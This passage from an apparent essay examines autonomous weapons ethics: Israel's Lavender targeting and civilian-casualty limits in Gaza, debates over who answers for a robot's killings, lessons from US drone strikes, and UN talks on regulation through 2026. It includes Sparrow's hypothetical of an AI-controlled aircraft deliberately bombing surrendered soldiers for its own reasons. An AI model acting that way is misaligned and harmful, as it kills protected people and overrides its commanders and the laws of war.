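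The *New York Times* later reported a similar limit. According to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), the military gave mid-ranking officers authority, immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said that its forces had kept to the law.

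The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, reports that the earlier limit was five civilians, or ten on rare occasions. It cites a senior officer who said the military leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was under threat. Nobody calculated the figure of 20 from the value of a junior militant. A threat to Israel's existence makes winning the war more important, but it is much less obvious that it makes killing one low-ranking fighter at home worth the deaths of four times as many civilians.

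Fortune (2024) reports that the army tended to bomb these men in their homes and routinely used unguided bombs, because the targets were of low value. One intelligence officer told *+972*, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". Yet the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior operative. Sharkey called choosing the more precise weapon the easy problem, but here the army often didn't do it because of the cost.

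How well a limit protects civilians also depends on how accurately someone can count them. Sources told *+972* that some of the systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building, and Nukta notes that the *New York Times* called the model used to assess the risk crude. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the monitoring group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That count doesn't show whether the strikes were lawful, because the proportionality test depends on the harm the attackers expected and the military value of each target.

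Officers authorised the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But one source in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man. Nobody can weigh a militant's importance against the lives of his family and neighbours in that time. Senior people had already weighed them once and set a single limit on civilian deaths for all junior operatives. This is close to the arrangement that Schmitt and Thurnher propose, though the limit was far less cautious than one civilian per tank. It is awkward for Sharkey as well, because experienced human commanders chose the limit.

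## Responsibility, the lessons of drones and the call for international rules

A court could in principle try the officers who set the limits in Gaza. But Sharkey fears that autonomous weapons may create an accountability gap, where there is nobody a court could fairly try after a wrongful killing.

### Who would answer for a robot's killings?

Sharkey argues in his 2012 article that a robot cannot answer for what it does because it is not an agent. *Killing Made Easy* puts this more bluntly: "You cannot punish an inanimate object." The people behind the robot can all blame one another. Sharkey thinks it would be unfair to blame the obvious candidate, the commander who sent the robot on the mission, because the fault may lie with the person who programmed the mission, the manufacturer, or the senior staff and policymakers who decided to use such robots at all. Any of them could also claim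 that somebody had damaged the robot or tampered with it.

This shows that the culprit would be hard to find, but someone could still be responsible. Investigators of an airliner crash face much the same list of suspects, and they often work out what went wrong because they have the wreckage and the flight recorders. On a battlefield, the enemy may have the wreckage, and the army that launched the robot may have the only data. Better records would make the cause easier to find, provided the army let outsiders see them.

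Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which Sharkey cites in his 2010 paper, argues that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility that no amount of evidence would close. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned but acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

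Sparrow looks for someone to charge instead. The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. And a machine that learns from experience will do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. A commander answers for artillery shells that land off target, but that case is different because the machine chose its target itself. Sparrow thinks that punishing the machine would require it to suffer, in a way that would make people feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine capable of such suffering would matter morally as much as a soldier does, so there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

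Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who have enough will of their own to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to deserve punishment. He believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these machines would be unethical. If an army ruled that the commander is always responsible, it would sometimes punish officers for things they could not control.

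Sharkey can't easily adopt this argument. Sparrow's gap arises only when a machine's choices are in some real sense its own, and Sharkey insists that a robot is no more a moral agent than a thermostat. Sparrow himself accepted the comparison with artillery for the weapons that existed in 2007, which leaves the commander responsible. If Sharkey is right about robots, his accountability gap is mainly the practical problem of tracing a fault through a long chain of people.

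### Blame and tolerance

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues against Sparrow using his own comparison between robots and child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them kill. Nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings, even though they didn't control every shot. It is at least negligent to hand a weapon to someone not competent to use it, or for a commander to launch a robot that is not fit for the job.

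That seems right, and it also applies to today's AI systems, whose behaviour can surprise the engineers who trained them. A commander who knows a system is unreliable and uses it near civilians is reckless, even if he doesn't foresee the particular mistake.

But a system can fail even when everyone has been careful. Simpson and Müller address this with an idea from engineering, the tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

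Public authorities would set the tolerance level for robots, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the permitted uses. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by failing at their own task. Nobody would be to blame for some other deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this, and give the example of a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Such a robot could be permissible if it put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk were as low as the technology allows.

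Simpson and Müller respond to the objection that robots shift danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians. They build on an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 1 + 10 = 11. This second policy saves more lives but seems wrong because it endangers some people for the sake of others. Simpson and Müller compare robots to a third policy, which removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million, leaving 10 expected deaths and making everyone safer than before.

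This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it depends on whether robots would lower the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller note that Arkin expects them to and Sharkey expects the opposite, but do not try to settle who is right. Much of the dispute about responsibility therefore depends on whether the machines can distinguish civilians from combatants.

How many civilians armed robots would kill also depends on how often armies would use them. If robots halved the civilian deaths per attack but armies attacked three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half. A regulator could measure a robot's error rate before its release, but could not know how many missions a government would later send it on.

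### Courts and other ways to enforce the law

Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, doubt that individual blame matters so much. In a passage Sharkey quotes, they call trials after the event "just one of many mechanisms" for making armies obey the laws of war. They warn that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians.

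Sharkey answers that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option", and that without accountability to enforce the law, many more civilians could be in danger. The first claim restates his position, and the second is a prediction for which he offers no evidence. A government can inspect weapons before buying them, pay compensation and withdraw a faulty model without sending anyone to prison. Compensation doesn't require anyone to be at fault, so it could reach a victim's family even when a trial would be unfair.

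However, these mechanisms work only if somebody outside the army can find out what happened. In Simpson and Müller's example of a malaria pill, one patient's hallucinations can't show that the drug is too dangerous. Somebody has to count the side effects across everyone who took it. Similarly, one farmer's death can't show that a robot has exceeded its tolerance level, and the army holds the figures that could. The American use of drones had already shown how a government might respond to a request for such information.

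### From drones to robots

The Predator was a surveillance aircraft until the United States armed it in February 2001. By Sharkey's account, the CIA used one to kill in Yemen in 2002 and later had what amounted to its own air force over Somalia, Yemen, Afghanistan and Pakistan. An enemy commander is a lawful target in a war, but the legal basis for killing a suspect without trial far from any battlefield is much less clear. A US presidential order also prohibits assassination.

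Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, raised the matter at the General Assembly in October 2009. He asked the United States for its legal justification and for an explanation of how the CIA was held accountable for its choice of targets. The United States declined because the operations were covert. In 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, replied publicly that American targeting, including drone strikes, complied "with all applicable law, including the laws of war". In a report to the UN that year, Alston wrote that the law also requires states to be open about their procedures and safeguards, and that without disclosure they have "a virtual and impermissible license to kill".

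Koh may have been right about the strikes, but Alston had the better case on the narrower point that nobody outside the government could check. Sharkey cites Pakistani press reports that 14 al-Qaeda leaders and possibly more than 600 civilians were killed, but adds that no one knows the true figures. These figures also leave out lower-ranking fighters, so they can't show what proportion of the dead were civilians.

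In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*, Sharkey infers that autonomous weapons could extend such killings further, partly because they would need fewer people. Drones still need crews and many support staff, but he expects autonomy to let a single soldier start a large attack. Predators had flown 250,000 hours by June 2007, added another 150,000 in the next fourteen months and passed a million in 2010, all with human pilots. A government that didn't need pilots could keep many more armed aircraft over a country.

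Sharkey also gives examples of soldiers finding new uses for machines. The MARCbot was a small robot with a camera for looking under cars. One American unit loaded some with anti-personnel mines, drove them into alleyways where insurgents were hiding and set the mines off.

Officials could use an autonomous weapon for targeted killing by choosing the victim in advance, giving the machine a photograph and leaving it to decide whether a person it finds is the one in the picture. In 2012 Sharkey thought that face recognition might eventually allow this in limited circumstances. The United States also carried out "signature strikes", attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Software could search for such patterns over a whole province.

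The inference is plausible, but it rests on a single case. The United States acquired armed drones in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, and the attacks would probably have led it to kill more suspected terrorists abroad even without drones. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the drones and how much from the new policy.

Strawser, whose paper precedes Sharkey's in the journal, draws a very different lesson from drones. In "Moral Predators" he argues that nobody should order a person to risk death unless doing so achieves something that safer means can't. If a robot can defuse a bomb just as well, it would be wrong to send a soldier to do it by hand. So if an attack is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a pilot in a cockpit, the commander has a duty to use the drone.

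Strawser and Sharkey could both be right. Strawser's duty to use drones applies only to justified attacks, and it lapses if drones make it harder to spare civilians. His argument also excludes weapons that choose their own targets. Sharkey can accept that a killing that would be wrong with a sniper's rifle is still wrong with a drone. He worries that governments will order more wrongful killings when they risk no pilots. Commanders can use Strawser's principle to choose a weapon once an attack is justified, but it can't stop a government from ordering an unjustified attack.

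### Are drone pilots morally disengaged?

Sharkey also makes a psychological argument in *Killing Made Easy*. He describes the history of weapons as one of fighting from increasing distances, which helps armies because soldiers are afraid of dying and many are reluctant to kill. He cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Sharkey acknowledges the severe criticism of Marshall's methods but thinks other evidence supports the general finding. At Wissembourg in 1870, for example, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open ground and hit 404 of them. This is weak evidence of reluctance to kill, since fear also makes soldiers shoot badly.

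Drone pilots are thousands of miles from their targets. Some writers call them "cubicle warriors", a phrase in the title of an article Sharkey cites. The fear is that a pilot who sees people only as shapes on a screen will stop thinking of them as people, and so will not feel the guilt that might otherwise hold him back. This moral disengagement could increase when the pilot only monitors the aircraft instead of controlling it, because people tend to feel less responsible for outcomes they don't think they control. That would support Sharkey's prediction that autonomous robots will make the problem worse.

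Much of the evidence about drone pilots consisted of quotations. One young pilot compared the work to a video game. Others described killing people during a shift and then having dinner with their children, a contrast they found hard to bear. Sharkey mentions reports of a new kind of battle stress from this double life. He is rightly cautious in the abstract of his 2010 paper, where he writes of "alleged" moral disengagement.

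By then, several studies had reported physical and emotional fatigue among the American crews who flew Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan, and growing tension in their private lives. These findings do not fit the picture of the drone pilot as an unfeeling gamer. A drone's camera can show its pilot a massacre he cannot stop, or civilians being killed by his own missile. One proposed remedy is to show crews abstract images instead of realistic ones. That would probably reduce the stress, but it would also make it easier to forget that the targets are people.

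Drone pilots' distress is a poor measure of whether they are morally disengaged. People who felt nothing about killing would probably find the work less distressing, but long shifts can also cause distress, and a pilot who feels detached when he fires may be distressed by it a year later.

We also can't learn much about autonomous weapons from the experience of drone crews. A drone crew may watch a man for days before killing him, and then see the result. Someone supervising a swarm would see far less of each target, and if humans were out of the loop, there would be no pilot to feel anything. The people whose sense of responsibility would then matter are the commanders who launch the weapons and the politicians who approve them.

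### From an appeal to a ban

In 2010 Sharkey appealed to international leaders to address the issues in time. By 2012 he was explicitly calling for "a total global ban on the development of autonomous lethal targeting". In a note he referred readers to the 2010 paper for reasons beyond the legal ones to be uneasy about automated killing.

Sharkey thought existing law would apply too late. Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but a robot that can find people is not a weapon until someone arms it, and arming it may be simple. He also did not trust states to hold back in an emergency. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not say definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and Sharkey imagined governments reasoning the same way about robots. Sparrow had warned that once one country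 had weapons that needed no human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to get them. Simpson and Müller, who don't think the weapons are wrong in themselves, agree that it is easier to give up an advantage before anyone has it.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in April 2013. Governments have held their main talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that already bans blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair began developing a draft the next year. In September 2025 Brazil announced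 on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, and a year later more than 70 countries were ready to do so.

In September 2026 the members agreed on a non-binding text. *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (The News International, 2026) called it a breakthrough. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the expert group's report that month as heavily watered down. Løvold favours binding rules and is scathing about the convention, but he gives a detailed account of the review conference that followed in November.

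The plan there was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in support of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On the last night the majority gradually conceded on the wording. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal was still to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By half past three those words were gone, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

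The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the talks ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. It is still undecided whether the rules will be legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new laws found it disappointing but thought it "could have been much worse". Sixteen years after Sharkey's appeal, governments are discussing the issue, but the weapons are already in use, and The Express Tribune mentions growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

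Some observers and former military officials now suggest preparing for talks outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Sharkey recommended a similar approach in 2012. Coalitions of campaigners and willing governments had produced the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, but he saw little substantial use of the weapons afterwards and hoped the bans would become customary law. The war in Ukraine has weakened that precedent. Both sides have used cluster munitions, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.
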